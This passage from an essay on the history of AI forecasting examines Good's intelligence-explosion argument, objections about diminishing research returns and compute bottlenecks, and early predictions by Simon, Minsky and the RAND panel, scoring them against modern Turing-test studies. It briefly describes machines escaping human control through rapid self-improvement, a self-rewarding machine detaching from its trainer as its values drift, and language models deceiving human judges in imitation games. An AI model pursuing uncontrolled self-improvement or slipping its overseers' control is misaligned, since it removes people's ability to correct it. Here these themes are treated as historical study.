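Good's first three steps hold in all four cases, because every machine designs a better one. Only the case at the top right is an explosion in the full sense. At the top left, ability grows by a little under 5 percent a year and takes about 145 years to increase a thousandfold. At the bottom right, the machines arrive faster and faster, but together they add only about a fifth to the original ability. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he was assuming that the gains would not shrink quickly and that each generation would be short, or at least shorter than the last.

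Chalmers calls the assumption about gains the proportionality thesis and treats it as the most crucial one in the argument. The shorter intervals come from a separate idea, the "speed explosion". If the first generation takes two years and each machine does the same thinking twice as fast as the one before, the 25th generation would take less than four seconds. No factory could build a new computer in that time, so the calculation could apply only to software changes, and only if the machines could also test them in seconds. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but he thinks speed and intelligence could still go far beyond ours.

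In one intermediate case, the gain is 10 percent divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on). Ability would then grow without limit, but it would take about six billion generations to increase tenfold.

The percentages also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. The conclusion is therefore of little interest unless the measure agrees reasonably well with what we ordinarily mean by intelligence.

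### Do the gains keep coming?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling only because companies put far more labor and money into the research.

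Chalmers had expected the opposite. He suggested that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably bring breakthroughs and so lead to a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. His evidence was that Turing, whose design abilities were not so far above average, helped produce the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing machines. The example does not support a claim about many generations of machines.

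But the history of chips does not prove Good wrong either. Research became eighteen times less productive, and progress continued because research effort grew to match. If machines do the research, better machines increase the effort, and the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Economists express this as the returns to research effort, r, roughly the number of times ability doubles when total research doubles.

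A simple model shows why the value of r matters. Let R be all the research done so far, and let ability be A = Rʳ. If machines do research at a rate equal to their ability, then

dR/dt = Rʳ

If R starts at 1, the solution when r is 2 is R = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. When r is 1, ability grows exponentially. When r is ½, ability is 1 + t/2, so it rises by the same amount in every period but by a shrinking percentage. Research gets harder in all three cases, in the sense that each doubling of ability takes more research than the one before. Growth accelerates without limit only when r is above 1.

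According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the evidence on r suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion once machines do all AI research, but the data are limited and the models stylized. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because an estimate of r from recent years is much weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase than about the next few doublings.

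His best illustration of the danger is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model fitted this kind of growth with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and forecasters expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Good's argument needs a reason to think that the growth of machine intelligence will not slow in the same way.

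### Computers, factories and experiments

Another objection is that design is only part of making a better machine. Improving hardware also takes mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these can become thousands of times more efficient overnight. A single slow step limits the overall speedup. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times as fast.

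In recent arguments for an intelligence explosion, machines improve software, so they don't need new factories. They would write better learning programs and run them on existing computers. But researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Good saw this difficulty in his own field. He expected experiments on his theory of the brain to be "laborious and expensive", but he did not ask whether ultraintelligent machines' experiments would be cheaper.

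Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats AI research as a process with two inputs, cognitive labor and computing power, and holds that an explosion requires cognitive labor to substitute readily for computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, a shortage of one input increasingly limits what the other can contribute, and when it is above 1, either input can largely stand in for the other.

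For example, let labor be L, hold computing power at 1, and give both inputs equal weight in a standard economic formula. With an elasticity of ½, research output is 2L/(1 + L). A hundred times as much labor then raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of labor can raise it to 2. With an elasticity of 2 and equally clever machines, output is ((1 + √L)/2)², and the same hundredfold increase raises it to about 30.

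The evidence on this point is mixed. The 2026 paper on automated research reports that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is more optimistic about tasks that are hard to automate, arguing that they need not prevent an explosion if automation of the other tasks advances quickly enough. It concludes that there is a coherent pathway to a software-driven explosion, which is a much weaker claim than Good's "unquestionably".

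Chalmers similarly concedes that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of some resource, such as energy. But he thinks foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of machines, and that the machines would find new ones. Even if their intelligence increased only a little, a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

### One machine against a whole profession

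Good's definition compares the machine with "any man however clever", which means one person at a time. But thousands of engineers design a modern computer together, using tools and theories that earlier engineers left them. A machine could surpass each of these people at every task and still design computers more slowly than all of them together. In that case, the third step of Good's argument might be false even though the second is true of individuals.

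In his 1962 essay, Good thought that several machines could communicate so closely that they acted as one, whereas human committees depend on "the slow medium of speech". If the machines were linked closely enough, whether to call them one machine or several would be only a question of words. He left it to the machines to work out how they would communicate.

This works only if people can afford enough machines. At Good's 1959 price, a thousand of them would cost $100 billion. He hoped that the first machine would design a far more economical one. But that would already be the first step of the explosion, and if this objection is right, a single machine might not be able to take that step alone.

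A single ultraintelligent machine could, however, work alongside the engineers and make an existing research community more productive. The community could use the gains to build more machines. The process would start slowly and speed up as machines did a growing share of the work. Solomonoff's later timetable allowed about ten years for such a slow start.

Recent studies of automated research avoid the objection by starting after machines have taken over all the work of AI research, so they compare one research community with another. This makes the argument sounder, but it also moves the start of the explosion to well after Good's first machine.

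### Dates and odds

In the IBM lecture Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. That means between about 13 and 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if somebody developed one within the next hundred years, which he considered "odds on", or more likely than not. His overall confidence in success by 1989 was therefore lower than the range alone suggests, because it could not exceed his confidence in success within the century.

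Good argued that the cortex has about five billion neurons, which is a great many to imitate. But he also argued that electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that people can select designs intelligently, while evolution is wasteful and blind.

Good mentions neither superhuman ability nor an explosion in the forecast. But he doubted that any artificial brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size, so he probably expected the explosion soon afterward. Muehlhauser (2016), who collected early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, also reads the passage as predicting an explosion within a few decades.

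| Year of text | What would happen | When | How sure Good was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | "Odds on" that it would happen within a century |
| 1962 | A machine designs a better one, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 | "For what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
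| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | None stated in the forecast |

Along with his 1962 guess of 1978, Good estimated a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, as Muehlhauser transcribes it, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good warned that his expectations might be wrong, and that people might have to be content with machines of only modest intelligence and an immense memory.

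In 1965 he gave a later limit for a more demanding machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century was over. The same sentence continues with the last invention and the intelligence explosion, and further predictions follow. They are separate claims, and he did not hold them all with the same confidence:

- People will build a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
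- They will do so by the end of the year 2000.
- The machine will lead to an intelligence explosion.
- It will be the last invention that people need to make. In his conclusions Good left out the condition that the machine must be docile.
- The explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way".
- The first such machine will need to do a very large number of things at once. Earlier in the paper he had written that this was not entirely certain.
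- A very large artificial neural network is "likely" to help people achieve it.
- The machine will have high linguistic ability, and its education will rely partly on positive and negative reinforcement.

"More probable than not" covers at least two of these claims together, that people will build the machine in time and that it will be the last invention they need to make. Unless one claim nearly guarantees the other, each must be well over 50 percent likely for both to be more probable than not. If Good had given the machine a 70 percent chance, and the second claim a 70 percent chance once the machine existed, the chance of both would have been 49 percent. His use of "unquestionably" suggests that he evidently thought the second followed almost automatically from the first.

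Good's date applies to the building of the machine. He did not say how long the explosion would take or how far it would go. The forecast could therefore be wrong about the date and still be right about neural networks, or about what such a machine would do once built.

Later writers have often simplified Good's prediction. Chalmers, for example, reports that Good "predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000" but omits the odds. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but his new estimate of 1994, give or take ten years, allowed for a date as late as 2004. He also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines.

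## What Minsky, Simon and the RAND panel forecast

While Good was revising his dates, other researchers made forecasts that became better known than his. Most predicted what machines would be able to do but not how they would gain those abilities. Marvin Minsky, the exception, wrote repeatedly about machines that improve themselves, though he sometimes meant learning and sometimes redesign. The only date attached to his forecast comes from a magazine quotation that he disputed.

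### Ten years for chess, twenty for any work

In November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their four predictions for the next ten years:

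- A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing.
- A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein give, "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

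All four predictions were due by late 1967, and none required a machine to improve itself. A computer could become chess champion by learning from its games or rewriting its own program, but it could also do so by running a good human-written program on a fast machine.

Elsewhere in the address, Simon said that researchers now knew, at least in a limited area, how to program computers to learn to solve problems that have no systematic method of solution. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. He also mentioned a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, from the customer's specifications to the final design. This computer was already a machine that designed machines, though not ones that could design others.

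Simon ended with a much broader, undated forecast that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Four decades later, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position.

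Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* put a date on the broader forecast, predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This again describes an ability. Designing computers is work that people do, so the forecast implies that machines would be able to design them by 1985, but Simon did not single this out or suggest that progress would then speed up.

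He did expect programming to be automated, and thought the programmer's occupation was more likely to die out than to become powerful. He meant mainly that compilers would improve until people could instruct a computer in something close to ordinary language. People would still decide what the program should do, and the computer would translate their instructions.

### What the RAND panel was asked

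The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, forecast more systematically. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer questioned six panels of experts, one each on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately because in open debate a persuasive speaker or a reluctance to back down in public might sway the result. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

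Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel, for example, first suggested inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the invention a 50 percent chance of having arrived, then took the median. In the last two rounds, they reported the state of opinion to the panel, asked dissenters for their reasons, and reworded questions that seemed ambiguous.

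The median forecast for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had changed the wording between rounds, and the panel's membership had changed too, so they could not tell how much of the shift came from experts changing their minds. Each panel averaged only 14.5 replies per round, so a few people could shift a median considerably.

The final list on automation has 25 items. The panel's median date for the widespread use of automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning was 1979. Its median for a "symbiosis" that extends a person's intelligence by connecting the brain directly to a computer was 2010, but a quarter of the panel expected this before 1985 and a quarter after 2600. The science panel's median for the same item was 2020.

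A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 comes between these two items. The list runs in order of median date, and Gordon and Helmer include "high-IQ machines" in their picture of the world in 2000, so the median for this item lies between 1979 and 2000. They define understanding as the ability to answer questions printed in English. Like Turing's imitation game, this item tests only what a machine can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability.

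One item does suggest self-improvement through learning. It predicts that computers with "motivation by education" will be built on production lines. This sounds like a mass-produced child machine, but the wording is too obscure to be sure what such a computer would learn or how anyone would check.

No item on the final automation list or among the 31 on the science panel's list concerns machines designing machines. The closest suggestion was that computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer put it to both panels in an early round, but it appears in neither final list. The experts proposed the developments themselves, so few of them probably had an intelligence explosion in mind, five years after IBM had printed Good's lecture. The idea of using computers as "colleagues" instead of servants surprised Gordon and Helmer.

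### Minsky's survey of 1961

Minsky had thought much more about how a machine might improve. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 1961, he wrote that the world was on the threshold of an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated, by intelligent problem-solving machines". But he added that his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring", and he gave no date.

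Much of the survey deals with learning. In the simplest scheme, a trainer rewards the machine when it responds well. If p is the probability that the machine makes a certain response, a reward changes it to

p′ = θp + (1 − θ)

where θ is a number between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.9, one reward raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.55, and ten in a row raise it to about 0.83. The trainer doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, only how to recognize success. But reward can only select from what the machine already does, and Minsky was not convinced that such gradual learning should play a central role in intelligent machines.

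He also described a machine that learns which signals tend to come before a reward and then uses those signals to reward itself. It could eventually "detach itself from the Trainer, and become autonomous". This resembles Turing's pupil, for whom an angry expression comes to replace the cane. Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift until they no longer served any useful purpose.

A harder problem is working out which decisions deserve credit for a success. A game of chess might involve a million small decisions inside the machine, and giving each a millionth of the credit would teach it very little. Minsky's main example was Richard Friedberg's attempt to make a machine learn to write programs. The machine generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer and tested them on tasks such as combining two binary digits. When a program worked, each of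 its instructions became more likely to appear in the same place again.

Friedberg's machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance. Changing one instruction usually makes no difference to a program or ruins it, so small changes rarely show how to improve it. After several modifications to the machine, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, it was still slightly worse than chance. Minsky concluded that these modifications had helped only by making the search more random. He thought credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together.

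Friedberg's machine combined the two versions of self-improvement, because it was supposed to learn by reward to write programs. Its failure suggested that a method good enough for adjusting the weights in a checkers program might be useless for this.

Minsky found a more promising route to redesign in the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw. It compares its current state with its goal, finds a difference, and looks in a table for a method of reducing it. In one example it had to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S". It first swapped the two halves, because S was on the wrong side. Then it replaced "not-P implies Q" with the equivalent "P or Q", because the goal contained "or" rather than "implies". Finally it swapped P and Q.

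People had to tell the program which kinds of difference to look for. Its creators proposed that it search for useful differences itself when it faced a new kind of problem. Minsky called this "bootstrapping", because the program would use its problem-solving ability to improve some of its own methods. He called the idea old and familiar, but thought this was perhaps the first specific proposal for how to do it. Simon had therefore helped propose a self-improving program, though he did not base his ten-year predictions on it. Solomonoff later noted that the attempt failed.

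Minsky made one checkable forecast in the survey, that simple networks modeled on the brain would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with more deliberately designed programs, although he thought they might supply useful components. Good predicted nearly the opposite in 1965, that a very large artificial neural network would probably help people build an ultraintelligent machine.

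### A rapid evolutionary process, 1966

Five years later, in an article on artificial intelligence for *Scientific American*, Minsky considered what would happen once programs could improve themselves. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the main passage. Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process and could recognize an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as another problem to solve.

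In his 1961 survey, Minsky explained why a program would need both abilities. A program that can only tell which of two versions is better has to try version after version, and the number of possible versions is enormous. Knowing how the parts of a problem fit together can make the search far shorter. His example was a search with ten choices at each of 20 steps, which has 10²⁰ possible paths. If the program can find four intermediate goals, it has five searches of 10,000 paths each, or 50,000 in all.

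Minsky argued in 1961 that a universal machine with enough external memory can answer any question about its own description that a larger machine could answer. He was replying to some philosophers who doubted that a mind could fully understand itself, since a complete model would have to contain a model of the model, and so on. His argument removes the objection in principle, but the machine might take far too long to answer.

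In 1966 Minsky thought that existing programs were "not quite smart enough" to improve themselves and could deal only with programs much simpler than themselves. Von Neumann had similarly argued that automata below a certain size can build only simpler automata. Once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, Minsky wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He was not sure that people could keep control of the machines, and he expected the presence of intellectually superior beings to change human activities and aspirations completely.

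This is the design version of self-improvement, because the program examines its own workings and changes them. Minsky gave no date, though "not quite smart enough" suggests that he thought the remaining gap was small. He also gave no reason why the process would be rapid.

### Genius within months, 1970

The most famous forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" (between 1973 and 1978) there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

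Minsky later disputed the quotation, and there are other reasons to be careful with it. Darrach was not always accurate, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". His article also reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. It would have been very bold at that stage to expect a machine to read Shakespeare within three years. But Darrach wrote that he had checked the prophecy with other researchers. Many found the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, which would mean 1985, but they all agreed that there would be such a machine.

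The dispute affects the date more than the general idea, since Minsky had already predicted rapid self-improvement under his own name in 1966. In *Life*, though, the machine "educates itself", which suggests learning, whereas the 1966 program was to work on its own design.

Learning alone would be unlikely to produce the result the quotation describes. A machine that learned a hundred times as fast as a person could get through twenty years of education in about ten weeks, but it would still have only average intelligence afterwards. To reach genius level and go beyond it, the machine would probably also have to improve the way it learns or thinks, a step the quotation doesn't mention.

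A few pages later in the same article, Darrach reported what the men at Project MAC, the MIT computing project where Minsky worked, expected. A computer that can program a computer would lead "in fairly short order" to one that can design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". He then quoted Minsky as saying, "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control." This is close to Good's 1965 argument, but Darrach was paraphrasing when he described the spiral, and it is unclear how much of the description came from Minsky.

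Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, had come to the idea of self-programming through practical work. He and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum used a computer to solve problems in chemistry, and found that writing a new program for each problem held them back. Lederberg wondered whether they could teach the computer how they wrote the programs and "then let it program itself". After some early success in chemistry, he was convinced that computers could do this in any field and would, in the reasonably near future, write programs that write further programs. He wanted to save labor, and did not predict that each program would be better than the one that wrote it.

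### The forecasts by version

In the table, "neither" means that the forecast concerns only what machines will be able to do, so it could come true whether they gain those abilities by learning, by redesigning themselves or entirely through the work of human engineers.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted for | Version | How clear the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, imitation game | 1950 | About 2000 | Neither | Clear |
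| Dartmouth, significant advance | 1955 | Summer of 1956 | Neither | Vague |
| Simon and Newell, four predictions | 1957 | 1967 | Neither | Clear for chess, less so for the others |
| Good, useful artificial brain | 1959 | About 1972 to 1989 | Neither | Vague |
| Minsky, brain-like networks will not compete | 1961 | Never | Learning | Fairly clear |
| Good, machine designs a better one | 1962 | 1978 | Design | Clear |
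| Gordon and Helmer, IQ above 150 | 1964 | Between 1979 and 2000 | Neither | Clear |
| Gordon and Helmer, "motivation by education" | 1964 | Between 1979 and 2000 | Learning | Obscure |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | By the end of 2000 | Design, for the explosion that follows | Clear, but only the machine has a date |
| Simon, any work a man can do | 1965 | 1985 | Neither | Clear |
| Minsky, self-improving programs | 1966 | No date | Design | Clear about the process |
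| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | About 1984 to 2004 | Neither | Clear |
| Minsky in *Life*, average human intelligence | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Neither | Clear, but he disputed it |
| Minsky in *Life*, genius and beyond | 1970 | Within months of the above | Learning, as worded | Ambiguous, and he disputed it |
| Project MAC, computers design better computers | 1970 | "Fairly short order" after computers can program | Design | Clear about the process, but second-hand |
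| Lederberg, programs that write programs | 1970 | "Reasonably near future" | Design | Clear about the process, vague about the date |

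## How the forecasts of learning machines came out

People often score an old forecast by asking whether its most famous sentence came true. A fairer method takes six steps:

1. Find the original wording and read what surrounds it.
2. Separate the claims, since one sentence may make several.
3. Note the date, the odds and any conditions.
4. Decide whether the forecast concerns the learning version of self-improvement, the design version or neither.
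5. State what would count as fulfilment.
6. Judge the date and the substance separately, because a forecast can name the right event and the wrong year.

The fifth step is the easiest to abuse because we already know what happened and can choose a test that gives the result we prefer.

### How earlier reviewers scored AI forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommended some of the same steps. They advised reviewers to reduce each prediction to something observable and to state its hidden assumptions without weakening or strengthening the claim.

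Their statistics had to leave out most of this detail. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year for "human level AI". If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent machine, or for one somewhat below human level, Armstrong used that date unchanged. The statistics therefore treated a machine that far surpasses everyone, like Good's, as the same event as a machine of average ability, and left out how the machine would get that ability.

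The predicted dates varied widely, but experts and non-experts tended to place AI similarly far ahead. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 fits this pattern, but Turing's guess of fifty years does not.

Armstrong and Sotala describe Turing in one place as predicting a 30 percent pass rate by 2000, and in another as predicting that an AI would pass the Turing test by then, which is a much bolder claim. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of language models that imitate particular people, treats the 70 percent figure as a prediction about machines around 2000, not as the criterion for passing.

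Muehlhauser read the forecasts in their original sources and found that context changed the meaning of some of them. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but he also argued on economic grounds that people would keep an advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face services and work in rough surroundings. Muehlhauser dates this prediction to 1960, not 1965, which moves its deadline from 1985 to 1980. The famous forecasts were not typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty.

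Muehlhauser had doubts about the collections of forecasts too. The one he examined had only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, none of them by Solomonoff, whose 1985 timetable should have qualified. Like Armstrong and Sotala, Muehlhauser compared forecasts by the date they gave for machines reaching roughly human ability. He quoted Good on machines that design machines, but neither his review nor theirs separated that idea from self-improvement through learning.

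Recent forecasts are easier to score because they come with probabilities. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey in which experts gave the years by which each milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. He judged that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and game playing. Turing gave no probabilities for his date, so we cannot tell how confident he was in it.

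### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with some 10⁹ binary digits of storage could play the imitation game well enough that average interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes. This forecast doesn't cover either kind of self-improvement, learning from experience or designing machines.

In 2000 an ordinary home computer could store far more than 10⁹ digits, so Turing was right that engineering would not be the obstacle. The program was still missing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that many people tried to build a machine that could pass in the 75 years after Turing's article, and that none succeeded before the recent language models. "Passing" usually means that interrogators do no better than chance. That is harder than Turing's 70 percent, so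 an older program could have met his forecast and still failed the test, but Jones and Bergen mention none that did.

Their own experiment, which they first reported in March 2025, follows Turing's design closely. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages in each.

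Some language models received only brief instructions and background information. Others also received instructions to adopt the "persona" of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the results in Turing's terms, as the share of games in which interrogators correctly picked the person.

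| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31 percent | 24 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55 percent | 35 percent |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72 percent | 58 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74 percent | 53 percent |
| ELIZA | 82 percent | 73 percent |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83 percent | 75 percent |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators judged it to be the human in 73 percent of its games overall, far more often than they chose the actual person. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's forecast with the Prolific participants and narrowly missed it with the students.

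ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of the forecast's mark with one group of interrogators, which shows how modest the forecast was. But it might not have done as well in 2000. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. Interrogators who had never used a polite chatbot would not have had that reason.

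Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with a limit of 15 minutes and 205 new participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Tripling the time made ELIZA easier to detect, but people still could not pick out the language models.

One could object that the researchers who wrote the persona deserve part of the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would admit to being an AI. The objection matters little for Turing's forecast, because he predicted that people would be able to *program* computers to play well. It matters more to anyone who uses the result to measure what the model can work out for itself.

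In a Finnish experiment, described in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) explained the game to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own instructions, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the human ones. The judges could ask anything, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right (47 percent), 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, but even the top of that range is below 70 percent.

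Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to do better than chance, partly because everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. Instead, this difference misled the judges. In 23 assessments they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right only twice. Segersven and Henttonen also summarize an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear convincingly.

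Success at conversation may not extend to other kinds of imitation either. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and estimating colors (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, 2026). They found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing, which is a weaker result than finding the two indistinguishable.

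### How close the tests are to Turing's

The five-minute limit, typed messages and interrogators without special training all match the forecast. Turing's article is less clear about whether the machine and its human rival should both pretend to be a woman, as the man does in the party game Turing started from. Jones and Bergen point out that this version would probably be harder for the interrogator, because both the machine and the human would be deceiving.

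The conversations were quite different from the ones Turing imagined. His interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In the first experiment, only 12 percent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 percent included small talk. Turing foresaw that a machine might have to hide its strengths. In his example, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer 100 too low. In the recent games, too, a witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human.

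Storage is the one condition that the tests clearly do not meet. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, about 6,500 times what Turing allowed. That is well within the range he estimated for the storage capacity of the whole human brain, but he thought the game would need only a small fraction of that capacity. A much smaller program might also win 30 percent of its games, but these experiments do not show that.

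Machines had probably passed Turing's mark a little before 2025. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators talked to one witness at a time. They judged GPT-4, with its best instructions, to be human in 49.7 percent of games, and real people in 66 percent. If half of the witnesses had been machines, the interrogators would have been right about 58 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 56.5 percent for a controlled version of the test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024).

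These two tests were easier for the machine because the interrogator could not compare it directly with a person. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators had detected the machine more than 90 percent of the time. So Turing's forecast came true in substance between 2023 and 2025, depending on which form of the game we require. It took about seventy-five years rather than the fifty he predicted.

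Turing's forecast of January 1952 erred in the other direction. He said it would take at least 100 years, until 2052 or later, for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred. The Finnish judges could ask anything and had far more than five minutes, yet almost half of their verdicts were wrong. Turing had a jury in mind, which might do better than one person, but a machine that does this well against single judges surely stands "a chance". His forecast now looks too cautious by a quarter of a century or more.

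Turing also expected that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments about whether a machine could pass the Turing test and what passing would mean. They suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems rather than its intelligence. Anyone who says today that a machine thinks can still expect an argument, so the forecast was wrong about 2000 and has not clearly come true since.

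### A child's education and a model's training

Turing's proposed method, the child machine, should be judged separately. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, Muggleton (2012) identifies three routes to machine intelligence in the 1950 article: programming it by hand, letting it learn from scratch, and combining learning with logic and background knowledge. His own field, inductive logic programming, belongs to the third. The machines that now win the game were built mainly by the second route, and nobody programmed their conversational ability by hand.

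People build a large language model by giving it random parameters and training it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it further with rewards for good answers. The program that adjusts the parameters is short and simple compared with what it produces, much as Turing hoped. The random start resembles his unorganized machine of 1948 even more closely. He was also right that reward could be only part of the teaching, and that the teachers would know little about what happened inside the pupil.

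Turing wanted to teach a machine through rewards and punishments first and language second, but a present-day model learns language first, from text, and is trained with rewards later. This order avoids a difficulty Minsky described in 1961, which is that reward can only select from what a machine already does. Friedberg's program-writing machine hardly ever produced anything worth rewarding, whereas a model trained on a large amount of text produces many passable answers before it receives any rewards.

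The amount of teaching is where Turing was furthest off. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in twenty years:

150 × 60 × 16 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.05 billion

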